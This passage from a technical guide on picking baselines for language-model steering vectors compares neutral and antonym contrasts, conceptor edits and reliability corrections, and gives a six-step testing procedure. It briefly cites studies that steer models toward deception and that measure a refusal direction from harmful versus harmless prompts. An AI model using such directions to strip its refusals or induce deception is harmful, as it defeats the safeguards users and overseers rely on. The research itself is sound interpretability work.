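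Texts from the opposite pole moved by the same amounts, and for them the shifts count as losses. This has to happen when a linear classifier scores a fixed push. If the score is $f(h) = w \cdot h + b$ and $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

$$f(h + Du) - f(h) = D\, w \cdot u$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$, so steering moves every text equally far in the same direction. Whichever baseline the researcher chose, this fixed shift can't strengthen praise in one review and criticism in another.

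The comparison also favors the antonym baseline, because the researchers trained the classifier to separate the two poles, as the antonym direction does. In the worked example, a push of length 1 raises valence by 1 along love minus hate and by 0.83 along love minus neutral. If the classifier had learned to separate love from neutral text, its weights would point along (3, 2, 0), and the same pushes would score 0.83 and 1. The experiment is good evidence that a neutral baseline makes a poor vector for moving between poles, but it doesn't test how well such a vector adds praise to text that expresses no opinion.

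The gap is still much larger than in the worked example. If the classifier measured only position along the antonym direction, the cosine between the two directions would equal the ratio of the two shifts, about 0.19. Assuming the step from neutral text to the midpoint between the poles is at right angles to the line joining them, that step would then be about five times as long as half the distance between the poles. This rough estimate suggests that the poles share far more with each other in these models than in the worked example, which used invented numbers.

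#### Results for each kind of neutral text

The researchers tried two neutral references for each concept. The table shows averages over the five models, and their appendix gives the results for each model. The antonym shifts vary slightly within a concept because the matched push length depends on the reference.

| Concept | Neutral reference | Shift, neutral baseline | Shift, antonym baseline |
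|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | plain description | 0.068 | 0.297 |
| Sentiment | statement of indifference | 0.060 | 0.282 |
| Political leaning | plain description | 0.025 | 0.377 |
| Political leaning | undecided speaker | 0.059 | 0.374 |
| Depression | ordinary life | 0.089 | 0.222 |
| Depression | denial of the symptom | 0.029 | 0.214 |

The antonym for depression was flourishing, as in "My usual hobbies fill me with excitement and delight". Contrasting depression with ordinary life produced a direction that steered all five models more strongly than the direction from contrasting it with a denial, even though the denial direction had carried over best to new topics. This supports the suspicion that the consistent part of the denial direction largely represents the word "not".

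Sentiment shows a similar pattern. Subtracting statements of indifference gave a direction that was much more stable across topics than subtracting descriptions did, but it moved the score less in four of the five models. A direction can therefore be stable across topics without steering well. If a researcher picks the neutral texts that give the most stable direction, the stability may come from a phrase those texts repeat.

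Steering was least reliable for political leaning because of Qwen 2.5 3B, where the neutral baselines moved the score slightly in the wrong direction. Even the antonym baseline moved that model's score by only 0.058, compared with about 0.40 to 0.53 in the other four models.

### Strengthening whichever pole a text shows

A push that depends on the text can strengthen both poles. The simplest version measures which side of a reference point $c$ the activation is on and pushes it further that way:

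$$h' = h + t\,\big((h - c)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Here $t$ sets the strength and $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages that define the direction. Steering with the love-minus-hate direction makes a loving text more loving and a hateful one more hateful. The researchers compared this steering with conceptors that keep 20 directions, using pushes of the same typical length. The table shows the average change in the evidence for each text's own pole (love or hate).

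| Texts used for fitting | Method | Positive texts | Opposite texts | Settings where both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive and opposite | single direction | +0.134 | +0.145 | 30 of 30 |
| positive and opposite | conceptor | +0.030 | +0.032 | 30 of 30 |
| positive and neutral | single direction | +0.042 | -0.024 | 4 of 30 |
| positive and neutral | conceptor | +0.018 | -0.008 | 7 of 30 |

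The 30 settings are 15 combinations of model and concept, each tested with two neutral references. For the antonym fits, the reference changes only the push length, so their 30 results are far from independent. The neutral fits differ more between references because the researchers refitted them for each one.

The neutral fits fail because neutral text doesn't lie between the poles. Suppose love is at (3, 6) and hate at (-3, 6) on valence and intensity, with neutral text at (0, 0). The direction is then (3, 6) and the reference point is (1.5, 3). Relative to that point, hate is at (-4.5, 3), and its dot product with the direction is 4.5. Because this is positive, the method treats hateful text as on the loving side and pushes it toward love.

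Adding hate to the concept texts, which makes the direction run from neutral text to the midpoint of the poles, doesn't help. Amplifying along that direction did not improve both poles in any of the 30 settings, because both poles almost always lay on the same side of the reference point.

With antonym fits, the single direction gave larger average gains, but the conceptor was more dependable. It improved both poles in 56 of 60 individual fits, compared with 38 for the single direction. Which one is better depends on how well the poles separate along the line. The researchers compute the share of the variation along it that comes from the gap between the poles:

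$$S = \frac{d^2/4}{d^2/4 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the poles and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each pole along the line. When $S$ was at least one half, the single direction did better in all 25 fits. When $S$ was lower, the conceptor did better in 26 of 35. $S$ is one half when the poles are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92 if the scores follow bell curves. Amplifying along the antonym direction is risky if it separates the poles less well than that.

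### Results on generated text

In the matched comparisons, the researchers edited activations but didn't generate text. In a separate test, all five models wrote responses to 596 inputs, which were reviews, political statements, and sentences about depression or well-being. A judge model, GPT-6-Luna, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and wasn't told which was which. The steered response won if it expressed the input's own pole even slightly more strongly, and ties counted as losses.

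| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 75.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.4% |
| Conceptor, one direction | 50.1% |
| Conceptor, all directions | 47.1% |
| Add the average over both poles | 14.4% |
| Add positive − negative | 13.4% |
| Amplify along positive − negative | 11.8% |

All the methods based on averages did far worse than asking the model for a stronger response. The antonym vector worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, and even there it won between 20.5% and 34.2% of comparisons, depending on the pole.

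These low rates more likely come from a push too weak to change most responses noticeably than from one that moved every text toward the same pole. A strong push toward praise should produce a large gap between positive and negative reviews. The antonym vector won 16.3% of comparisons on positive reviews and 12.9% on negative ones, while the corresponding ratios in the earlier Gemma experiment were 0.64 and 0.16.

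The instruction also had an advantage because it asked for almost exactly what the judge rewarded. Still, for well-being, the one-direction conceptor won 61.4% of comparisons and the instruction won 50.2%.

The test included no vector built with a neutral baseline, so it can't show which baseline steers text best. The researchers also averaged activations taken at the last token before the response, after eight examples of strengthened responses, so the vectors may encode some of that task as well as the concept.

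### Separation between the texts and steering quality

An antonym baseline usually gives a larger difference between the two sets of texts than a neutral one. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether a larger difference makes a better steering vector. They used 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits and deception to writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. They built each vector from answers to 20 questions under five prompts that encouraged the behavior and five that encouraged "opposite or neutral behavior", and steered with coefficients from 1 to 20.

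Separation did not predict how strongly the steered answers showed the behavior (correlation of -0.045 across the 50 behaviors, p = 0.76). But the paper defines separation inconsistently. One passage defines it as the difference between the activations of the two sets of texts, which would be the length of the vector. Another defines it as the difference in how strongly the two sets show the trait, according to a judge model. The result is more relevant to the choice of baseline under the second definition, because it suggests that a direction built from texts at opposite extremes need not steer better than one built from a milder contrast.

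The study compares behaviors, not baselines for the same behavior. A large separation for sycophancy and a small one for double spacing give little evidence of what would happen if someone replaced the negative texts for sycophancy.

The drop in trait expression at high steering strength could also hide a real relationship. As the coefficient grew, trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. If Bas and Novak didn't rescale their vectors to equal length, the longer ones would have passed the peak at smaller coefficients. Averaging over all coefficients would then lower their scores because of their length.

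A vector can also be long because its estimate is noisy. When Bas and Novak used more examples, the difference between positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved and tolerated larger coefficients. The noise formula for Feature Stories accounts for the shrinkage. With $N$ texts per pole, noise makes the estimated vector's squared length about $1 + k/N$ times the true one. With $k$ around 10, ten texts per pole double the squared length, and the excess fades as the number of texts grows. Choosing the baseline that gives the longest vector can therefore mean choosing the one with the fewest or most erratic texts.

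Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model to take on the behavior. The scores measure trait expression on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. The baseline may also be part of the reason. Pirates and Marie Curie don't have opposites the way extraversion and honesty do, so the negative texts for those groups were probably closer to neutral. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Steering also lowered coherence in every group, to an average of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

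### Training for control in both directions

Reversing the sign of a vector reverses the change to the activations, but it doesn't always reverse the effect on the text. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an edit to the model so that coefficients of +1 and -1 shift its behavior in opposite directions. The method starts from a pair of antonyms, "honest" and "dishonest", inserted into template sentences, so it needs very little human input.

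1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in that word, and stop before it answers. The two activations at the last token are about 95% alike. Their difference, $d$, is the reference axis.
2. Repeat this with the edit switched on at +1 and again at -1, and measure how the difference between the two prompts has changed each time.
3. Train the edit so that these two changes point in opposite directions along $d$, one widening the gap between honest and dishonest and the other narrowing or reversing it.
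4. Penalize the edit if it changes the next-word probabilities too much, or if the two settings don't put the model's preference for one answer over another on opposite sides of the unedited model's preference.

An ordinary steering vector can't meet the third requirement at the layer where it is added, because adding $\alpha v$ to both activations leaves their difference unchanged. Clark instead rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices, so the effect on the activations depends on the input.

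After training on 800 pairs, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 6.9 times as high as simple prompting on a steering test of 1,360 new moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. The score measures whether a method's two settings move the model's choices in opposite directions. Clark reports that a vector extracted by plain arithmetic failed the same test. In one example, a model still rejected white lies when told to pretend to be dishonest, but accepted them with the edit set to -1.

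Clark compared the method with prompts such as "You are honest", not with carefully engineered ones. Results varied noticeably between training runs, and the experiments cover only honesty. Which sign means honest is arbitrary, so it has to be checked on a few examples after training.

At a coefficient of 0, the model is unedited and may already be close to the honest end, like the polite default answers in the earlier example. The two settings can then satisfy the training requirement even though one of them barely changes the answers. The method also has no setting for answers that don't involve honesty, because both ends come from the antonym pair.

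### Moving each text to a chosen position

To turn a concept down without turning up its opposite, an edit has to take into account how much of the concept the text contains. An affine edit does this by measuring the text's position along a direction relative to a reference point $r$, then moving it to a chosen position $s^*$:

$$h' = h + \big(s^* - (h - r)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

With the neutral average as the reference point and $s^* = 0$, the edit moves every text to the same position along the direction as neutral text. In the worked example, the edit along love minus neutral moves the loving text to (0, 0, 10) and leaves the neutral sentence unchanged, whereas subtracting a fixed vector damaged the neutral sentence.

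Along this direction, the edit moves hateful text from (-3, 2, 10) to (-1.85, 2.77, 10), making it less unpleasant but more intense. Editing only texts that score above the reference point avoids this problem. Along the love-minus-hate direction, the same edit moves both the loving and the hateful text to (0, 2, 10), which removes the sentiment and keeps the intensity.

The reference point matters as much as the direction. Many people erase a concept by deleting an activation's whole component along a direction, which uses the zero vector as the reference. Doing this with the direction love minus the empty prompt, (3, 2, 6), changes the neutral sentence from (0, 0, 10) to (-3.67, -2.45, 2.65). The sentence contained no love, but it loses most of its format because the direction also contains format. The sentence stays the same if the reference is the neutral average.

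The midpoint between the poles is a riskier choice. The business letters described earlier are normally slightly friendly, so setting every letter's valence to the midpoint, 0, makes them all colder than normal.

The conceptor filter in *The Geometry Of Conceptors* also edits activations around a reference point. It replaces $h$ with $c + C(h - c)$, where $C$ is the conceptor and $c$ is usually the average activation on the texts used to fit it, so it shrinks $h$ toward that average. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) matches both the average and the spread of activations on the target texts. Both methods need target texts, so anyone who uses them to remove a concept still has to decide which texts count as neutral.

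## How to test a choice of baseline

You can compare baselines for a concept in six steps, using one model, one layer and a few hundred texts.

### Step 1: Write down the question

The test needs one sentence saying what the direction has to do and on which texts, such as "find the love letters in a sack of mixed mail" or "make hateful replies loving". It also needs a written description of what should happen to texts that show the concept, texts that show the opposite and neutral texts. For the customer service model that should gush less, gushing replies should become plain, plain replies should stay as they are, and rude replies should not become ruder. It helps to set these expectations before you see any results, because Step 5 counts the inputs that break them.

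### Step 2: Collect the texts

You need texts that show the concept, texts that show its opposite, neutral texts and a broad sample of the kinds of text you will use the direction on. To tell related concepts apart, you also need texts for each one. The concept, opposite and neutral versions should share a setup so that their topics and lengths match. In Feature Stories, 128 texts per group gave fairly stable directions. Holding out some whole topics for steps 4 and 5 lets you test the directions on new material.

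Some mismatches are easy to filter out automatically. *AutoLexSteer* builds vectors that move a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", by contrasting two lists of clue words. It drops a pair of lists if their lengths differ by more than two tokens, or if a clue is a near-synonym that gives the answer away. About a quarter of the pairs remain after these and other filters, so it helps to write more texts than you need.

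### Step 3: Build all the directions and compare them

One test is to subtract each baseline from the concept average and compute the cosine between each pair of resulting directions. If all the cosines are close to 1, the choice of baseline hardly matters for this concept. However, the cosines can be misleading if the directions were computed from some of the same texts.

#### Shared texts share their noise

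Suppose you build love minus hate and love minus neutral from the same love texts. Any error in the love average then enters both directions. Let the true directions have length 1 and cosine $c$, and let every average have an independent error of squared length $q$. The cosine you measure is then about

$$\frac{c + q}{1 + 2q} \;\text{ with the same love texts,} \qquad \frac{c}{1 + 2q} \;\text{ with separate love texts}$$

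With ten texts per group and the noise level of Feature Stories, $q$ is about 0.5.

| True cosine | Measured, separate love texts | Measured, same love texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Reusing the love texts always raises the cosine between the directions, by up to 0.5, so unrelated directions can look related. With 128 texts per group, the increase is only about 0.04. Sharing baseline texts also raises the cosine between directions for different concepts.

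#### Correcting for noise

Estimating the two directions from separate texts removes the error they would otherwise share, but the remaining noise makes the cosine between them too low. You can correct for that if you know how closely estimates of the same direction from different texts agree.

1. Divide each set of texts into halves A and B, with every topic entirely in one half.
2. Build each direction twice, once from the A halves and once from the B halves.
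3. Take the cosine between love minus hate from A and love minus neutral from B. Do the same with A and B swapped, and average the two results to get $c_{\text{obs}}$.
4. Take the cosine between the two versions of love minus hate. This is its reliability, $r_1$. The two versions of love minus neutral give $r_2$.
5. Divide the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

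$$c_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{c_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

For example, an observed cosine of 0.60 between two directions that each have a reliability of 0.90 suggests a true cosine of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. The correction works because noise from separate texts lengthens both vectors but has almost no effect on their dot product, and the reliability measures how much the noise lengthens them.

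In the table above, each reliability is 0.5, so the correction raises the separate-text cosine from 0.40 to 0.80, which is correct. It also raises the shared-text cosine from 0.65 to 1.3, which is impossible for a cosine.

The reliabilities have to be for sets of the same size as those used to compute the directions you compare. If two halves of a set agree at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, estimates the reliability of the full set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula for a similar problem with correlations. If the halves agree at 0.82, the full set has an estimated reliability of about 0.90.

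#### When not to correct

Estimates of the same direction from different texts sometimes barely agree. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits texts into halves by topic in twenty different ways. In one model, differences of means taken at the last token had a reliability of 0.858 in English, 0.708 in Hausa and 0.105 in Yoruba. If two directions each had a reliability of 0.105, correcting for unreliability would raise an observed cosine of 0.08 to 0.76, even though it is almost pure noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) sets a minimum reliability and does not correct anything below it. Collecting more texts is better.

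High reliability doesn't show that a baseline is good, either. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured a refusal direction in a small Qwen model by subtracting the average over 256 harmless instructions from the average over 256 harmful prompts. Both the formula and the measurements gave a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the layer, between directions computed from separate halves of the data. But the harmful and harmless sets came from different collections, so they probably differ in style and topic as well as harm. Any such difference would be present in both halves, so it would make the direction more stable.

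#### An example from speech

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was the average over emotional recordings minus the average over neutral recordings by the same ten speakers. The directions looked much more alike when they shared speakers than when they came from different speakers, and he attributes about a third of their apparent similarity to shared voices. The directions that shared speakers also shared neutral recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

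Across different speakers, the "angry" direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". If the cosine of "surprise" with itself is also about 0.65, the corrected cosine between the two emotions is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. They are then nearly the same direction, although 0.60 alone suggests only moderate overlap. Sadness was clearly separate, as its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

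If two directions are this close, you can test whether the remaining difference is real. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts one unit-length direction from the other and scores new cases along the difference. If both directions estimate the same thing, the difference is mostly noise and shouldn't separate new texts reliably.

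### Step 4: Find out what else each direction carries

You can test a baseline by rewriting a few dozen neutral texts to change a single property, for example by making them longer, more formal or more excited, or by moving them to another topic. You then score both versions along the direction from each baseline. For each direction, dividing the average change in score by the gap in score between concept texts and neutral texts shows how easily the property could be mistaken for the concept.

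The table shows this for the four love directions in the worked example. Intensity rises by 2, which is the intensity level of the love texts, and format rises by 6, which is the difference in format between the empty prompt and a full sentence.

| Direction | Gap between love and neutral | Effect of intensity | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love − hate | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Love − neutral | 13 | 31% | 0% |
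| Love − empty prompt | 13 | 31% | 277% |
| Love − corpus mean | 10.5 | 29% | 57% |

When the direction is built with an empty prompt, changing the format shifts the score almost three times as much as love does. A 31% effect of intensity may be acceptable for scoring bills, but not for scoring match reports.

You can also list the words that a direction promotes. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to score every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the direction by the same matrix shows which words it raises and lowers most. If a love direction promotes "dear" and "sincerely", it also represents the format of letters. The words it lowers most often come from the baseline, so "tablespoon" among them would suggest that the neutral texts include too many recipes. The lists are less dependable for early layers, because later layers still transform what is added there.

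### Step 5: Steer both ways and count the inputs that move the wrong way

You can test a baseline by steering the model on new inputs that show the concept, inputs that show the opposite and neutral inputs. Each input gets both a positive and a negative coefficient, and the added vector has the same length for every baseline. Scherbakov and colleagues set this length to 10%, 25% and 50% of the average activation length, which is a reasonable range to start with. You can then score each output for the concept and compare it with the unsteered output for the same input.

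#### Why averages are not enough

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed why the comparison has to be made input by input. They tested steering in two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they steered the model with seven coefficients from -1.5 to 1.5, measured its preference for the answer that shows the behavior, and fitted a line to the results. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering moved the model's preference the wrong way.

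Some of this came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether "A" or "B" marked the behavior, so the effect of the letters should have canceled out. But steering still worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter varied between datasets. Balancing the texts on both sides of a subtraction doesn't guarantee that the vector works equally well on all inputs. It helps to count, separately for each answer format, topic and length, the inputs that steering pushes the wrong way.

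Joschka Braun followed this up in a master's thesis released in February 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 question pairs and testing it on 500 new questions. He also wrote the training prompts in seven ways, such as adding an instruction to show the behavior or five examples of it. All seven worked on average, but the vectors shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43% of the test questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50%.

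#### Counting for a choice of baseline

The expectations from step 1 determine which changes count as going the wrong way. For the customer service model, a plain reply that turns rude is a failure, even though its gushing score fell as intended. Counting only gushing replies would miss this.

A vector with no effect also sends about half of the inputs the wrong way by chance, so a test should include steering with a few random vectors of the same length for comparison. Kuli's four random vectors left the average probability of "neutral" speech at 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.60 without steering, while the emotion directions cut it to between 0.01 and 0.13. A measured share of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 inputs per group, and about 4 with 500.

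You should also check whether the steered output shows a different concept from the one you wanted. When Kuli steered Moshi toward anger, a classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. Steering toward surprise gave 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happy. A linear classifier separated angry from surprised recordings with 88% accuracy at one of the steered layers, so the model did contain the information to tell these emotions apart. But the directions were made by subtracting neutral speech, which left in each one the features that lively emotions share.

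Removing half of this shared part made anger more probable than happiness, at 0.29 to 0.16. Removing all of it cut the probability of anger to 0.02. Surprise got worse in both cases. Kuli didn't try a sibling average, which would be the natural next baseline to test.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) turns this check into a test by scoring each vector on both its own target and a rival one, such as Kantian and utilitarian ethics. If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the part that distinguishes them makes up $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length, which is only 5% when $c = 0.9$.

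A test should also include inputs unrelated to the concept. For these, AutoLexSteer measures damage by the change in perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, its vectors raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 0.08. Vectors made by subtracting the input embeddings of the two words raised it by 1.42 and steered less well.

Finally, reading some of the outputs can reveal effects that a single score for the intended concept wouldn't. Hiramatsu and colleagues extracted 128 concepts from steered responses and grouped them into eight clusters. For a plain difference of means, the clusters covered a wide range of unrelated topics.

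#### Warning signs before steering

Braun found that two properties of the training pairs predict which behaviors steer well. One is how far apart the two groups lie along the direction, relative to their spread. The other is how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average difference. Individual differences were about twice as long as the average difference vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, their average cosine with the average difference is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

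These signs are useful for comparing concepts but not for comparing ways of writing the texts. When Braun added an instruction to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. This may be because the repeated instruction adds the same vector to every pair's difference, as a phrase repeated throughout the baseline texts would. His results are also correlations from a single model on multiple-choice questions.

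### Step 6: Try a second opposite and a second neutral set

One way to test a baseline is to repeat the comparison with a different opposite, such as indifference or cruelty instead of hate, and with neutral texts by another writer or model. If the conclusions change, they depend on the particular opposite or neutral texts used.

A rule from Varshney helps to decide whether the direction itself has changed. He compared a model's refusal direction with the one in a compressed copy, and counted it as changed only if the cosine between them was below the copy's own split-half agreement by more than twice the spread across random splits. In the copy with 4-bit weights, the split-half agreement was 0.980 and the spread was 0.005, so the threshold was 0.970. The cosine was 0.965, so the direction counted as changed. You can use the same love texts for both directions. Sharing them raises the cosine,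 so the rule may miss small changes but will rarely detect one that isn't there.

A changed direction may not matter in practice. In Braun's thesis, vectors for the same behavior from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 but similar average effects. They often affected different questions, however, so two baselines with equal average effects can fail on different inputs. In Feature Stories, five ways of presenting the same stories to a model gave directions with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Feature Stories averaged over the words of the stories, which were the same every time.

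### Symptoms of a bad baseline

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for unrelated concepts have high cosines | The baseline leaves the center or the sentence format in, or the directions share texts | Subtract an average over ordinary sentences; use separate halves |
| Two halves of the texts give different directions | Too few texts, or a baseline that already shows the concept, such as a polite default answer | Add texts; instruct the model to leave the concept out |
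| Opposite texts score above neutral ones | A neutral baseline has left in what the poles share, such as intensity | Subtract the average of the opposite and neutral texts |
| Neutral texts score above texts with feeling | A sibling average has removed emotionality | Test for presence first, with a neutral baseline |
| Very short or oddly formatted texts get extreme scores | An empty prompt, or neutral texts of a different length | Match length and format |
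| The direction is very stable but steers weakly | A phrase repeated throughout the baseline texts | Vary the wording |
| Subtracting the direction produces the opposite | An antonym baseline used to remove a concept | Use a neutral baseline and edit only texts that show the concept |
| Several concepts steer to the same result | A neutral baseline has left in what the concepts share | Subtract a sibling average |
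| Nearly half of the inputs move the wrong way | A poor contrast, a bias toward certain answer formats, or a concept without a single direction | Count by subgroup; try another opposite; if nothing helps, use a prompt |

### Which baseline to try first

| Question | Try first | Check it needs | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | Neutral texts on the same topics, in varied wording | Do opposite texts score above neutral ones? | If they do, and such texts occur in use, subtract the average of opposite and neutral texts |
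| Which of two poles does the text show? | Texts that show the opposite, matched in setup | Does a second opposite give the same ranking? | If the opposites disagree, average several; if many texts show neither pole, test for presence first |
| Which of several related concepts is it? | Sibling average, with each family of concepts weighted equally | Does the direction survive removing one family from the list? | If some texts show none of the concepts, screen them out with a neutral baseline |
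| Is a concept without an opposite present in mixed text? | Average over a broad collection in the same format | Do the promoted words fit the concept or only the format? | If they fit the format, use a narrower collection, such as stories for a story genre |
| Can steering add the concept to plain text? | Neutral texts like the inputs | Does the output show the right concept, and is it still coherent? | If a related concept appears instead, try a sibling average |
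| Can steering turn one pole into the other? | Texts that show the opposite | How many inputs of each kind move the wrong way? | If a random vector does about as well, change the contrast or use a prompt |
| Can steering remove the concept? | Neutral texts, with an edit that moves each text to the neutral average | Do neutral and opposite inputs stay as they were? | If opposite inputs become more intense, edit only texts that score above neutral |
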